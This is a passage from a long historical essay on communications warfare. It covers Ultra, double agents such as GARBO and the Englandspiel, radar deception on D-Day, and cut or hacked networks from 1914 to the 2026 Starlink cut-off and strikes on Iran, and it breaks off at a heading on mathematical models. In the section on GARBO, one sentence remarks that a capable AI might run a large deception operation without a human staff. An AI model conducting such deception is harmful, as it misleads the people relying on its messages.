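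A vendor who vanished may have quit or started again under a new name, and the study could not always distinguish the two. Even a vendor who took a new name would have lost his past ratings, which buyers on these markets use to choose sellers. The comparison with AlphaBay is useful because both markets closed in the same month, and most of AlphaBay's vendors had no reason to think that the police had been reading their messages. The comparison is still rough, because Hansa was smaller, its vendors may have been different to begin with, and they had good reason to fear arrest as well as deception.

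The wider trade survived. Dream Market, an existing competitor, took over much of the business, and after the EncroChat exposure many criminals bought phones from Sky or ANOM. They seem to have lost trust in one supplier rather than in encrypted phones generally. American prosecutors said that by announcing ANOM they wanted to shatter confidence in the whole industry. That may be harder than shattering confidence in one company, because people who need to communicate over long distances will usually risk using whatever is left.

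### The listening that nobody hears about

Ultra stayed out of the history books for almost thirty years. Accounts written in that time described the battles it had influenced and gave other reasons for the results. When Winterbotham revealed Ultra in 1974, historians had to rethink much of what they believed about the war in Europe. Deutsch was astonished by how little anyone had speculated about Allied codebreaking before then.

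Unsuccessful eavesdropping is even less likely to come to light. An intelligence service that spent two years breaking a cipher and found only routine reports has little reason to publicize it, and a police force that monitored a phone network without making a case has no arrests to announce. We know about EncroChat, ANOM and Hansa in detail because officials held press conferences about them.

Historians found some of Ultra's failures because its successes led them to search the archives. Bletchley provided full details of the German plan to invade Crete in 1941, but the island still fell, though the attackers suffered heavy losses. In September 1944 a decrypt showed German armored divisions moving to refit near Arnhem in the Netherlands. As HistoryNet recounts, Allied commanders failed to draw the right conclusion and dropped airborne troops there less than two weeks later.

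Hinsley estimated that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years and perhaps four. He admitted that such an estimate is speculative, and he had worked at Bletchley Park himself. Even if he was right, Ultra was an exceptional case, in which thousands of people read an enemy's most important messages for years. It shows how valuable listening can be, but a commander can't use it to predict what he would gain by leaving another network running.

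## Captured channels used to send false messages

In the Second World War, both sides caught enemy agents who carried radios and made some of them keep transmitting. In a turned channel like this, the captor decides what the radio sends while the other side believes its agent is still reporting. The British used turned agents to mislead Germany about the Normandy landings of June 1944. In the occupied Netherlands, German officers used captured radios to persuade London to send them more agents.

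### Running a turned channel

The captor has to catch the agent without the agent's employers finding out, then send messages that pass as his. HistoryNet notes that every agent had his own way of tapping out Morse code, which the officer receiving his messages could recognize. The easiest method is therefore to persuade or threaten the original operator into continuing to transmit. The captor also needs the agent's code and his security check, a deliberate mistake or other agreed sign that the agent includes in genuine messages and leaves out if the enemy is forcing him to transmit.

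For some time the captor sends largely true reports, because an agent who never supplies anything accurate will lose his employers' confidence. But accurate reports can get the captor's own soldiers killed, so someone has to find facts that the enemy can check but can't use. In Britain the Twenty Committee did this job. Its name came from the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001), a US Air Force staff college paper, describes the committee as the go-between for the armed services and MI5, the domestic security service that ran the agents. The committee released a mixture of stale and invented information.

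MI5 used Operation Torch, the Allied landing in North Africa in November 1942, to send the Germans true and important information. One of its agents wrote that a convoy of troopships and warships had left the River Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter bore a postmark from well before the landings, but MI5 timed it to arrive after the warning had lost its value. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but that his last reports had been "magnificent".

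The captor needs to know whether the enemy believes small lies before risking an important one. A service that trusts its agent will thank him, pay him and ask him for more information. The British learned from German questionnaires what the Germans did not yet know and sometimes what they were planning. The agents' long answers also helped British codebreakers, who could look for the same text in the enciphered messages the Germans used to pass it on. German payments to the agents often helped fund British intelligence work.

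A friendly reply shows only that the agent's handler is satisfied, or wants to seem so. The British could learn more because Bletchley Park was decrypting messages between the handlers and Berlin. Tavares calls this a closed loop. The British wrote the reports, used the decrypts to follow them through the German system, and changed the stories that the Germans did not believe.

### The German agents in Britain

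MI5 caught so many German agents partly because the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, told new arrivals to contact agents already in place. One was Arthur Owens, who had offered his services to MI5 in 1938. The Abwehr gave him a transmitter and sent other agents to him for help, and he handed them over to MI5. Of the 21 agents Germany sent to prepare for an invasion of Britain, 20 surrendered or were captured, and one killed himself.

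John Masterman, who chaired the Twenty Committee, wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". The Cipher Brief supports this claim by pointing out that decrypted German messages revealed no unidentified German agents at work in Britain. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)*, an independent researcher's study, treats the claim as an article of faith. The decrypts could not rule out a spy who reported by a route that Bletchley was not reading. But the German response in 1944 suggests that any such spy either did not know the invasion plan or was not believed in Berlin.

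The British argued at first over whether to use the agents to catch other spies or to deceive the German high command, and they did some of both. MI5 saved the agents the Germans trusted most for one large deception, because a major lie was likely to use up the trust those agents had earned through years of true reports.

### GARBO

The most successful of these agents, Juan Pujol, was never a captive. He was a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, and in 1941 he approached the British three times and was turned away each time. He then volunteered to spy on England for German intelligence in Madrid. Instead of going to England, he went to Lisbon and made up his reports from a guidebook, a few reference works and some magazines from the library. In one report he claimed to have met men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine, an unlikely detail that the Germans apparently did not question.

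Pujol sent 39 of these reports over nine months. One described a large, nonexistent convoy sailing from Liverpool to Malta, and decrypts showed the German U-boat command preparing to intercept it. When a British officer in Lisbon finally agreed to hear Pujol, Pujol showed him that report. The British realized that Pujol was the mysterious agent whom Berlin trusted, and by April 1942 they had brought him to London. MI5 gave him the codename GARBO and a Spanish-speaking case officer, Tomás Harris.

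Together they invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each, with the secret text hidden inside innocent-looking correspondence. From August 1943 they sent nearly everything by radio. The sub-agents were useful partly because GARBO could blame a false report on whichever of them had supposedly supplied it if the Germans caught it. MI5 could then get rid of that sub-agent by inventing a fatal illness or an arrest.

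Eventually MI5 did much the same to GARBO. In 1944 it told the Germans that he had been arrested, and later handed the network to his imaginary deputy. By the last months of the case, MI5 no longer needed GARBO himself, as long as the Germans believed in his network. Its officers sent German intelligence messages in English from a transmitter in their own office building.

### Fortitude

Operation Fortitude was the deception plan that protected the Normandy landings. Its southern part was meant to convince the Germans that the main landing would come further up the coast, in the Pas de Calais. *What's the Context?* (2014), a British government history article, describes the dummy landing craft, simulated radio traffic and reports from double agents that supported the story. The agents reported that General George Patton commanded an army group in Kent and Essex, opposite Calais, but its 11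 divisions, supposedly 150,000 men, did not exist.

Between January 1944 and the landings on 6 June, GARBO and Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages. MI5's agents usually reported fragments, such as a unit badge or a troop movement, and left German analysts to draw the false conclusion themselves. People may defend a conclusion more stubbornly when they have worked it out than when they were told it. A simpler reason for sending fragments was that no ordinary spy would have known the whole plan.

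MI5 also let GARBO warn the Germans of the real invasion, but only a few hours ahead, which was too late for the defenders to move much. The Los Angeles Times (1994) nevertheless calls the early warning a bold gamble. GARBO told the Germans to listen at 3 a.m. on 6 June, when he would report that troops at Southampton had received embarkation kit, including vomit bags. The German operator was not listening at that hour. GARBO complained angrily about the negligence, and his reputation rose when the Germans saw what they had missed.

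On 9 June, GARBO sent the false report that justified the effort, saying that Patton's army group had not moved and that Normandy was a diversion to draw German reserves away from Calais. Sending it took 122 minutes, but the Germans did not ask why nobody had located him. A historian quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* calls that a dangerously long time for any agent to stay on the air, since British direction finders would have had ample time to locate a genuine spy.

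According to Aspects of History's *D-Day and Intelligence*, Bletchley began breaking messages on the teleprinter link between Hitler's high command and Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, in April 1944. It could now follow the argument at a higher level. By this time the Allies were learning so much from German communications that they permitted jamming only in exceptional circumstances. One was the night of the landings, when bombers jammed the channels that directed German night fighters.

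According to MI5, the Germans kept two armored and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August, and Rundstedt overruled Rommel's proposal to send divisions from there to Normandy. GARBO does not deserve all the credit, because Hitler had always thought Calais the most likely landing place and many of those divisions would probably have been there on 6 June anyway. The deception probably mattered more in the following weeks, when a real army was ashore in Normandy and the Germans had much more reason to move them. On 29 July the Germans told GARBO that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

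### The Englandspiel

The Germans ran their own version in the Netherlands, the Englandspiel (England Game), against the British Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent agents into occupied Europe to arrange sabotage and support resistance groups. In November 1941 SOE parachuted in a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, and his radio operator, Hubert Lauwers. An informer betrayed Lauwers, and the Germans captured him with his radio and codes on 6 March 1942.

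Hermann Giskes, an Abwehr officer, made Lauwers, a captured SOE radio operator, transmit to London. Lauwers left out his security checks, confident that SOE would notice. Instead, The Independent recounts, London told him to prepare for another agent, who arrived on 27 March and was met by the Germans. The Germans used captured radios to ask for more agents, each of whom could bring more codes, equipment and information about SOE. SOE continued to ignore the missing checks. It even told one operator, "You ought to use your security checks", revealing to the Germans that the checks existed.

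Giskes's use of a turned channel differed from Fortitude's. An ordinary message naming a place and time for a parachute drop delivered agents straight to him, so he did not need to preserve SOE's trust for one decisive lie. SOE's Dutch section believed in an organization that existed mainly in German radio messages. For around 18 months, according to Malcher in *Dutch Resistance 1941-43*, the section thought it had 62 underground networks with some 420 Dutch members in training.

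Some people in London had doubts. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later claimed to have noticed that the Dutch messages lacked the mistakes that agents elsewhere made when encoding by hand in hiding, with the police nearby. If Marks remembered correctly, the Germans gave themselves away by being too careful, but his suspicion did not stop the flights.

The game began to fail in August 1943, when two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison and reached Switzerland. They reported that the Germans controlled the network. Giskes used a captured radio to tell London that the two men had gone over to the Germans, and the British locked them up when they reached England. By then SOE had grown suspicious enough that the radios were of little more use. Giskes ended the game on 1 April 1944 by sending London a mocking, unencrypted message.

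Counts of the agents the Germans captured range from about 40 to more than 50. The Germans killed most of them. SOE started again in the Netherlands later in 1944 with new leaders and new teams, but the exposure of the false network had made the British distrust the real Dutch resistance, which limited what it could contribute.

### Were radar stations spared to report a false fleet?

On the night of the Normandy landings, the Allies also deceived German radar. They could corrupt a station's reports without capturing it, by changing what its operators saw. Bombers flew slow, overlapping circuits towards the French coast, dropping strips of metal foil that reflected radar signals. Beneath them, launches towed balloons fitted with reflectors. On a radar screen, the result resembled a large fleet advancing at about eight knots. When the Allies rehearsed the deception in May, British radar operators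 in Yorkshire, who had not been warned, reported a very large convoy.

One of these imaginary fleets headed for the coast near Boulogne and the other for Cap d'Antifer, north of Le Havre. Both needed working German radar, which Allied aircraft had spent weeks attacking. *Pre D-Day attacks on the German radars on the Channel coast*, on a specialist's website (gyges.dk) that draws on British scientific intelligence files, confidently concludes that the Allies spared some sea-watching stations so that they could detect the false fleets. It reports that the Allies targeted every radar site of one type that guided night fighters, from Calais to Cherbourg, but ignored several sites that watched the sea, as well as the stations that guided fighters by a different method. It does not quote an order to spare the sea-watching sites.

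In his despatch on the campaign, *Air Operations by the Allied Expeditionary Air Force in N.W. Europe*, the air commander Leigh-Mallory (1947) explains that his forces made at least two attacks outside the landing area for each one inside it, to avoid revealing where the invasion was coming. ibiblio's *Number 37838*, a transcript of the same despatch, gives his other rules for radar. His pilots were to destroy sets that were hard to jam, sets that could track ships and direct coastal guns, and sets that endangered airborne troops. He does not mention leaving any station alone for the benefit of the false fleets, so his account does not settle whether the Allies spared any for that purpose.

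Stations could also have survived because the Allies ran short of time. Leigh-Mallory scheduled 42 sites for attack on 25 May, and three days before the landings he had confirmation that 14 were destroyed. He then limited the attacks to the 12 most important sites to conserve effort. The claim that the Allies deliberately spared some stations is plausible but unproven, and a radar still working near Boulogne on 6 June is therefore weak evidence for it.

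There is better evidence that the Allies adjusted their jamming for this purpose. Aircraft over the Channel jammed German radar but deliberately kept the jamming thin to the east, so that operators could make out the false fleets through it. Further west, where the real fleet was approaching, a German commander complained that powerful jamming had blocked the sets in the Seine Bay, according to his report reproduced in Ghost Bombers' *Postscript*. The Allies used jamming selectively to support the deception, blocking stations that might have reported the real fleet while letting others report the false ones.

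The results were mixed. The Germans issued an invasion alert for the Calais and Dunkirk area and sent torpedo boats to look for the fleet off Boulogne. At 10:15 that morning, about six hours after the aircraft had finished, a German air force log still listed the ships off Calais and Dunkirk as reported but unconfirmed. Leigh-Mallory believed that the other fleet, off Cap d'Antifer, had drawn fire from the shore, but surviving German records contain no clear sign that anyone noticed it.

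### What the deceivers depended on

The false army in Kent would have been hard to sustain if the Germans had been able to observe the county from the air. According to Leigh-Mallory, German aircraft made only 125 reconnaissance flights over the Channel area and four over the Thames Estuary and the east coast in the six weeks before the landings, and few came near land. Allied fighters had blocked the most obvious way of checking the agents' stories. The Germans might also have checked them through new spies, but MI5 cites the official history's judgment that GARBO's network supplied German intelligence in Spain with so much information that it stopped trying to send any to Britain.

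SOE had few independent channels in the Netherlands, which bordered no neutral country that agents could easily travel through. After two men got out, Giskes had to use his remaining credibility to discredit them. This gained him some time but could not restore the trust their story had damaged. A victim with few channels may also be slow to believe a true warning, because it arrives through an unfamiliar route and contradicts everything received through the familiar one.

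The victims in both cases had reasons to believe the false messages. GARBO's report matched what Hitler already believed, and his German handlers had little to gain by exposing a remarkable agent they had recruited themselves. SOE needed successes to justify the aircraft it borrowed from the Royal Air Force, whose leaders saw the flights as a distraction from bombing Germany. Hugh van der Mandele, an economist who has studied the Englandspiel, suggests that psychologists would call the Dutch section's failure tunnel vision rather than stupidity. He adds that other SOE sections also failed to heed signs that the enemy was running their radios.

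A more suspicious receiver could end such a game at its first message. In February 1942, a month before Lauwers's capture, the Germans arrested Willem van der Reyden, an agent of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Radio Kootwijk's *Het Englandspiel totaal* relates that he gave them his code, as his instructions allowed, and sent a message for them without his security check. MI6 then broke off contact. TracesOfWar's *England game* adds that MI6 had also detected an earlier attempt with another agent's radio. The Germans used much the same method on both British services within weeks, and the outcomes differed largely because MI6 acted on the missing check and the other service did not.

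The Germans in the Netherlands could tell more easily than the British whether their false messages were believed. When London believed Giskes, it sent an agent by aircraft. The British needed Bletchley to learn how German commanders judged the reports of Juan Pujol, the agent they called GARBO. Pujol had no such help when he was in Lisbon, and could not have known that U-boats were looking for a convoy he had invented. If he had happened to guess a real convoy's route, the U-boats might have sunk it. The crews simulating the fleet off Cap d'Antifer could not tell that night whether anyone on shore was watching, so they could not adjust what they were doing if nobody was.

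Pujol's months in Lisbon also show that one inventive man without a staff could deceive an intelligence service, at least if it wanted to believe him. Fortitude needed many more people. Officers had to remember what 27 imaginary informants had said over several years, get each report approved, and keep it consistent with the other agents' reports, the dummy landing craft and the fake radio traffic. The work also required people who could write convincingly in character and knew which true facts they could safely give away, though a capable AI might not need such a staff.

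## Networks that were cut, in whole or in part

Armies have also cut networks that they were reading or might have learned to read. Some of these cuts pushed the enemy onto a channel that was easier to intercept. Others were meant to paralyze the enemy for a few hours or days. In Lebanon and Iran, Israel reportedly listened for years before it destroyed or blocked its enemies' devices.

### Germany's undersea cables

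Early on 5 August 1914, hours after Britain declared war on Germany, the British cable ship *Alert* pulled up Germany's telegraph cables in the English Channel and cut them. Germany could still send messages overseas by long-range radio, but anyone with a suitable receiver could pick those up. It could also ask neutral countries to carry its telegrams, and some of their cables passed through Britain.

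In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico in case the United States entered the war, and offered support for recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. He sent the telegram to his ambassador in Washington over the American government's diplomatic line, which President Woodrow Wilson had opened to German diplomats, hoping to negotiate peace. The line ran through London, where Room 40, the Royal Navy's codebreaking office, intercepted the telegram and deciphered enough of it to see what it was.

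The British then obtained another copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City. This let them show the text to the Americans without admitting that they were reading messages on an American line. American newspapers printed the text on 1 March, and the United States declared war on Germany five weeks later.

The telegram is a famous example of an enemy losing one channel and revealing its plans on another, but Britain does not seem to have intended this. The navy had no codebreaking office when the *Alert* sailed. Britain cut the cables to isolate Germany from its ships, colonies and trading partners, and Room 40 grew up afterwards, as intercepted radio messages piled up. Zimmermann would hardly have needed an American line if Germany had kept its own cables, so the cut did help Britain get the intelligence. Wilson's offer, the route through London and the codebreakers' skill were just as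 necessary. Germany had also resumed unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February, which might have brought the United States into the war without the telegram.

### Landlines and radio in Normandy

In the Second World War, Bletchley Park could read German messages only if they were sent by radio, and most went by wire. *Ultra and Overlord* (Prados, 2019) cites a count by Alfred Jodl, Hitler's operations chief, of one day's traffic at Hitler's headquarters in January 1945: 120,000 telephone calls, 33,000 teleprinter messages and 1,200 radio messages. Radio messages made up less than 1 percent of the total, though some teleprinter messages also went by radio. If another 1 percent of the total had moved from wire to radio, the number of radio messages would have more than doubled.

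Before the Normandy landings, the Free French intelligence service drew up a sabotage plan called Violet at SOE's request. Volunteer engineers from the service that maintained France's long-distance underground lines carried it out. They meant to paralyze German command from 5 to 7 June 1944, according to Laurenceau in *French resistance in Normandy*. German wire communications worked badly from 6 to 8 June, so the Germans had to use radio, and the Allies could read part of what they sent. Laurenceau calls these messages unencrypted but also says the Allies partially decrypted them, so presumably some were in plain language and others in cipher.

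Allied bombing also damaged German communications, and its effect is hard to separate from the saboteurs'. It is also hard to tell how much the Allies learned as a result of the damage. Prados lists the main things that Ultra revealed between June and August 1944, including the German units at Cherbourg and the preparations for a counterattack at Mortain, and traces none of them to a damaged landline. On 9 August Hitler sent an important order by radio, telling his forces at Mortain to keep attacking although they risked encirclement. According to Prados, Hitler used radio because he no longer trusted the landlines after his own officers had tried to kill him on 20 July, so the switch did not depend on the Allies cutting any lines.

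Forcing the Germans off their landlines would not have helped the Allies if German commanders had met in person instead of using radio. On 17 June Hitler met Rundstedt and Rommel at Margival in northern France, where they decided on a large counteroffensive. The Allies learned from radio messages only that the men were traveling.

### The Starlink cut-off of 2026

A similar shift to radio took place in Ukraine in February 2026. The Ukrainian army depends on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops obtained terminals through third countries. By the end of 2025 they were attaching the terminals to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometers behind the lines (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The satellite link made the drones resistant to jamming and let pilots steer them in real time (The Insider,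 *No connection*). On 27 January a drone that the Russians had reportedly guided over Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

Ukraine's own troops needed Starlink, so Ukraine could not have it switched off along the front (The Washington Times, 2026). Instead, SpaceX first blocked terminals that were moving fast, as a drone does, and then blocked every terminal in Ukraine that was not on an approved list. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, dates the cut-off to 5 February.

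Russian drone pilots then had to pass on information by radio. A Ukrainian deputy battalion commander told Post (2026), in *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*, that he could intercept those messages. A Ukrainian special forces soldier said intercepts had begun to reveal troop movements and routes, sometimes a full day ahead. His account comes from *Russia's battlefield coordination collapses without Starlink, then Ukraine seizes a rare opening*, in which the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy retells a Wall Street Journal report.

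The same article says the cut-off helped the Ukrainians deceive Russian troops. Small groups attacked rear positions to make it seem that a larger force had broken through. Russian soldiers no longer had live video to show them otherwise, and a Ukrainian company commander said he heard them on the radio calling for troops to abandon positions.

The Insider credits Ukraine with retaking more than 200 square kilometers in less than a week after the cut-off, though *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* describes the Ukrainian counterattacks as localized. Russia's defense ministry claimed that two weeks without Starlink had not made its drone units less effective, according to a post that blue News reproduced. The ministry had an obvious reason to say so, and NATO and European officials saw a tangible effect at the front. But Russia was also damaging its own communications.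 On 10 February its regulator restricted Telegram, a messaging service that Russian soldiers used to coordinate, according to the Ukrainian news site Holovne v Ukraini, citing Bloomberg. The two changes came so close together that it is hard to tell how much of the disruption came from losing Starlink.

Ukraine's stated reason for the cut-off was to stop Russia from using the terminals, especially on drones. The intercepts were a side benefit, as they had been for Britain in 1914. Even Violet's stated aim was paralysis. These cases show that a cut can move traffic to a channel the attacker can read, but not that the attackers cut mainly for that purpose. The Dutch police are a clearer example of intent to catch displaced users, because they were already running Hansa when AlphaBay closed.

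### Cutting to paralyze

In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's communications to separate Saddam Hussein from his army. *Taking Down Telecommunications*, a 1993 Air University thesis, describes a network that was hard to destroy because command posts were 25 feet underground and telephone and fiber-optic cables were buried. Its author, Hust, was a US Air Force major who had flown 34 missions in the war. He writes that some switching stations, including one in the basement of a Baghdad hotel, were undesirable targets despite their military value, because bombing them might have killed civilians or damaged other buildings.

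Iraq had dedicated 40 percent of its civilian telephone system to military use. Hust explains why partial damage to such a system may achieve little. An army may need only a small share of the capacity, and the government can bar ordinary callers to keep the remaining capacity for soldiers. Performance therefore falls slowly at first. Further damage has a disproportionate effect beyond a certain point, but reaching that point may take a great deal of bombing.

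Colonel John Warden, an air power theorist who later helped plan the Gulf War campaign against Iraq, wrote in 1988 that he had found no really good example of a successful theater-wide attack on communications alone. He said the same of the Gulf War when Hust interviewed him in October 1992. Warden strongly favored attacking an enemy's command system, so his doubt carries some weight.

Hust still argued for taking down telecommunications. He thought information even a few seconds late could leave a commander reacting to events. He also thought attacks on software might affect more of a network than bombs while leaving it intact for use after the war. He considered feeding an enemy false information as well, which he called potentially "diabolical and rewarding", but in his scheme this requires much more knowledge of the system than physical destruction does.

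As Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat and used by the Ukrainian government and army. In Breaking Defense's *How US cyber operators could take on Iran in cyberspace* (2026), an anonymous former US cyber operator calls this an example of what not to do. He argues that Russia gave up a valuable source of intelligence and pushed the Ukrainians onto Starlink, which was faster, cheaper and closed to Russian intelligence. He does not explain how much Russia had been able to read. Ukraine would probably have wanted Starlink anyway once the war began, but the attack gave it an urgent reason to switch. The short-term disruption did not stop Ukraine from organizing a defense.

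In the second attack, on 12 December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telephone operator. About 24 million users lost service for days. In a Reuters interview republished by Business Recorder, Illia Vitiuk, head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said the hackers had been inside since at least May and probably had full access since at least November. He was fairly sure they belonged to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit.

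According to the SBU, that access would have let the hackers locate phones, intercept text messages and perhaps take over Telegram accounts. Kyivstar said no leak of customer data had come to light. The hackers could therefore have kept listening, but it is less clear how much they had learned.

The attack on Kyivstar seriously disrupted civilian life. Cash machines stopped working, air-raid sirens malfunctioned in some regions, and people lined up to buy SIM cards from other operators. About 1.1 million people lived in places that no other operator served. The army was largely unaffected because it used other systems, and Russia launched no major missile or drone attack during the outage. By 20 December, Kyivstar said it had restored all services.

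Vitiuk could not explain the timing of the Kyivstar attack and suggested that "maybe some colonel wanted to become a general". He had reason to make the attackers look foolish, and other explanations are possible. He thought they wanted to deliver a psychological blow. They may also have expected to lose their access soon. A year earlier, the SBU had caught Sandworm inside another Ukrainian operator because the SBU was inside Russian systems. But Vitiuk gave no indication that Kyivstar had been about to find the intruders.

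### Listening first and destroying later

On 17 and 18 September 2024, thousands of pagers and handheld radios issued by the Lebanese militant group Hezbollah to its members exploded, killing dozens of people and wounding thousands. The Washington Post reported the following month, citing unnamed officials, that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had begun getting the rigged radios into Lebanon in 2015. The officials said Israel used them only to eavesdrop for nine years, while keeping the option of blowing them up.

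The pagers came later and were less useful for eavesdropping because their users mainly received short messages. Hezbollah had adopted them as a fallback because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones, but Israel had booby-trapped the pagers.

Destroying the devices ended whatever Israel was learning from them. American officials said soon afterwards that Israel acted when it did because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives. If so, the intelligence was about to end anyway, and by waiting Israel would have lost the chance to attack. Most of what is known comes from officials who were proud of the operation, and they have not shown how much the eavesdropping achieved.

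Israel also tracked phones in its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. Iran's senior commanders did not carry phones, but their drivers and bodyguards did. On 16 June Israeli aircraft bombed the entrances of a bunker where the president and other leaders were meeting. Everyone at the meeting survived, though some guards outside died. According to an Arabic Euronews report (2025) based on the New York Times, Iran then banned smartphones for commanders, nuclear scientists and senior officials, and restricted their guards to radios. By acting on what it learned from the phones, Israel had shown Iran that letting guards carry them was a security risk.

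The ban did not end Israeli surveillance. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and an Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. *Inside the Plan to Kill Ali Khamenei* (Srivastava, Financial Times, 2026) reported that Israel had been watching through nearly all of the city's traffic cameras for years to learn where bodyguards parked, which hours they worked and whom they protected. Israel had also deeply penetrated Iran's mobile networks, according to the full text in The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026).

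According to the same report, Israel disrupted single components of about a dozen phone towers near the compound at the time of the strike. This made phones there seem busy when people called them, which stopped Khamenei's guards from receiving possible warnings. A caller who got a busy signal would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

The claim about the towers comes from the Financial Times's unnamed sources. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* reports that the Associated Press found two anonymous sources of its own for the hacked cameras. Those sources do not corroborate the claim about the phones. The only on-record confirmation is of a broader disruption. Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that space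 and cyber operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks, but he gave no details.

Iran's own authorities caused some of the disruption. Internet traffic in the country fell to 4 percent of its normal level that day while they were cutting off communications, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran plunges into near-total internet blackout as US-Israeli strikes continue* (2026). Hackers also used a popular Iranian religious app to send messages urging soldiers to defect, and reports attributed the operation to Israel (Arab 48, 2026). The blackout must have kept those messages from many of their intended recipients.

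After the opening strikes, former US operators told Breaking Defense that they expected the campaign to shift back towards collecting intelligence, because the attackers would want to know which Iranian leaders had survived, where they were and what they planned.

### Escalation and surrender

An attacker who cuts a government off from its forces cannot be sure what those forces will do on their own, which is most dangerous when the forces have nuclear weapons. Bracken (2020) argues in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications) that attacks on communications raise the risk of uncontrolled escalation and that military plans do not account for this risk.

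During the Cold War, American planners feared that the Soviet Union would attack US communications to make any retaliation disorganized and weaker. They responded by strengthening the network and by settling in advance who could order a nuclear strike if the president was dead or out of reach. In some circumstances, commanders would have authority to launch without a new order. These precautions made cutting the network less useful to an attacker. They also allowed more people to decide to use nuclear weapons, so cutting the network to prevent retaliation could make retaliation harder to restrain.

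Armed forces now use some of the same satellites and warning systems for conventional and nuclear operations. Bracken worries that civilian leaders might approve an attack they consider conventional without realizing it would damage an enemy's nuclear command. He wants planners to distinguish attacks meant to disrupt communications from attacks that disrupt them by accident, and to estimate the damage in advance, as they already do for civilian casualties. He does not propose a ban on attacking communications.

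His main real-world example is 11 September 2001, when the attackers were not trying to disrupt communications. The US military's air defense command needed someone from the aviation authority on an emergency call, but it took 14 minutes to get one, and that person knew nothing about emergency procedures. The president's aircraft headed for a base where crews had been loading live nuclear weapons onto bombers for an exercise. Vladimir Putin wanted to ask why American forces were going on alert, but the White House could not connect him to the president. None of this led to war, so the example is evidence that confusion spreads quickly, but not that confusion causes escalation.

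Something similar may have happened in Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Khamenei communication lines disrupted since Iran attacks, report says* relays an opposition outlet's unconfirmed claim that Iranian units may have fired missiles at Israel under standing instructions, without consulting the leader's office. If the claim is true, disrupting Iran's command links did not stop the launches and may have left nobody able to call them off.

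Cutting communications can also make a war harder to end. A government that wants to surrender has to tell its troops to stop fighting, and they have to believe the order. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant hiding on the Philippine island of Lubang, thought the leaflets announcing Japan's 1945 surrender were forgeries. He kept fighting until 1974, when his former commander came to the island and relieved him of duty. His case also suggests that corrupting messages can be dangerous, since soldiers who expect forged orders may reject a real order to surrender.

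### What separates the cases

Cutting a network makes most sense when the attacker needs the enemy out of touch for a short, known period. The French engineers wanted three days, and Israel may have needed only minutes. Intelligence that arrived after the landings or the airstrike could not have replaced the advantage of blocking messages while they were under way. The attack on Kyivstar had no such deadline, or at least Russia did not visibly exploit the outage.

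A former US operator told Breaking Defense that in any conflict longer than a raid, access to a network is best used for continuous intelligence collection. He added that once fighting has started, a cyberattack rarely works much better than ordinary munitions.

Some attackers cannot choose freely between exploiting a network and destroying it because they lack the necessary access. In 1991 the American supply system depended heavily on one switching center in Oman and a satellite link to the United States, according to Hust, but Iraq could not reach the center. A network's supplier has much better access. SpaceX could remotely disconnect Russian terminals across a whole front.

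Ukraine has since proved vulnerable to the same power. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) says that on 14 October 2026 Ukraine's military command reported that drones using the service were losing their connections above 160 kilometers per hour. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and then rose again. Unnamed sources in the Western press blamed the Trump administration, which was in a dispute with President Zelensky. Whoever ordered the restrictions could tighten or relax them without destroying anything, which made them useful for applying pressure.

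What an attacker gains from a cut also depends on where the users go next.

| Channel cut | What its users turned to | Could the attacker read it? |
|---|---|---|
| German undersea cables, 1914 | Long-range radio and neutral countries' cables | Yes, increasingly, once Room 40 was at work |
| German landlines in France, 1944 | Radio | In part |
| Viasat, 2022 | Starlink | No, according to a former US operator |
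| Kyivstar, 2023 | Other telephone operators | Unknown |
| Russian Starlink terminals, 2026 | Radio, then cables and other satellites | Yes for some of the radio messages |

Even a favorable shift may not last. By March 2026, Russian troops were laying cables between positions and using Russian and Chinese satellite services. Ukrainian soldiers estimated that the Russians had recovered about 60 percent of their earlier ability to coordinate, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Cable messages are much harder to intercept than radio, so Ukraine may have had only a few weeks to benefit from the change.

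Attackers are more careful with a network they need themselves. Saboteurs under Plan Violet had orders not to destroy exchanges and long-distance cables completely, because the Allies would want to restore them as they advanced. Ukraine needed a list of approved terminals because both armies used Starlink. In the Gulf War, the United States relied on civilian satellites for almost a quarter of its satellite communications with the region. Hust warned that an attacker might depend on the same satellite he wanted to deny to his enemy.

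## What mathematical models say about false and missing messages

An attacker who cuts a network never finds out what corrupting it would have achieved, so case histories rarely allow a direct comparison. Mathematical models do, if one accepts their assumptions. Some give the number of false or missing messages a group can cope with. Others give the value of the decisions people make after reading a message they cannot fully trust, or the best time for an attacker to use up a secret advantage.

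### Erasures and errors

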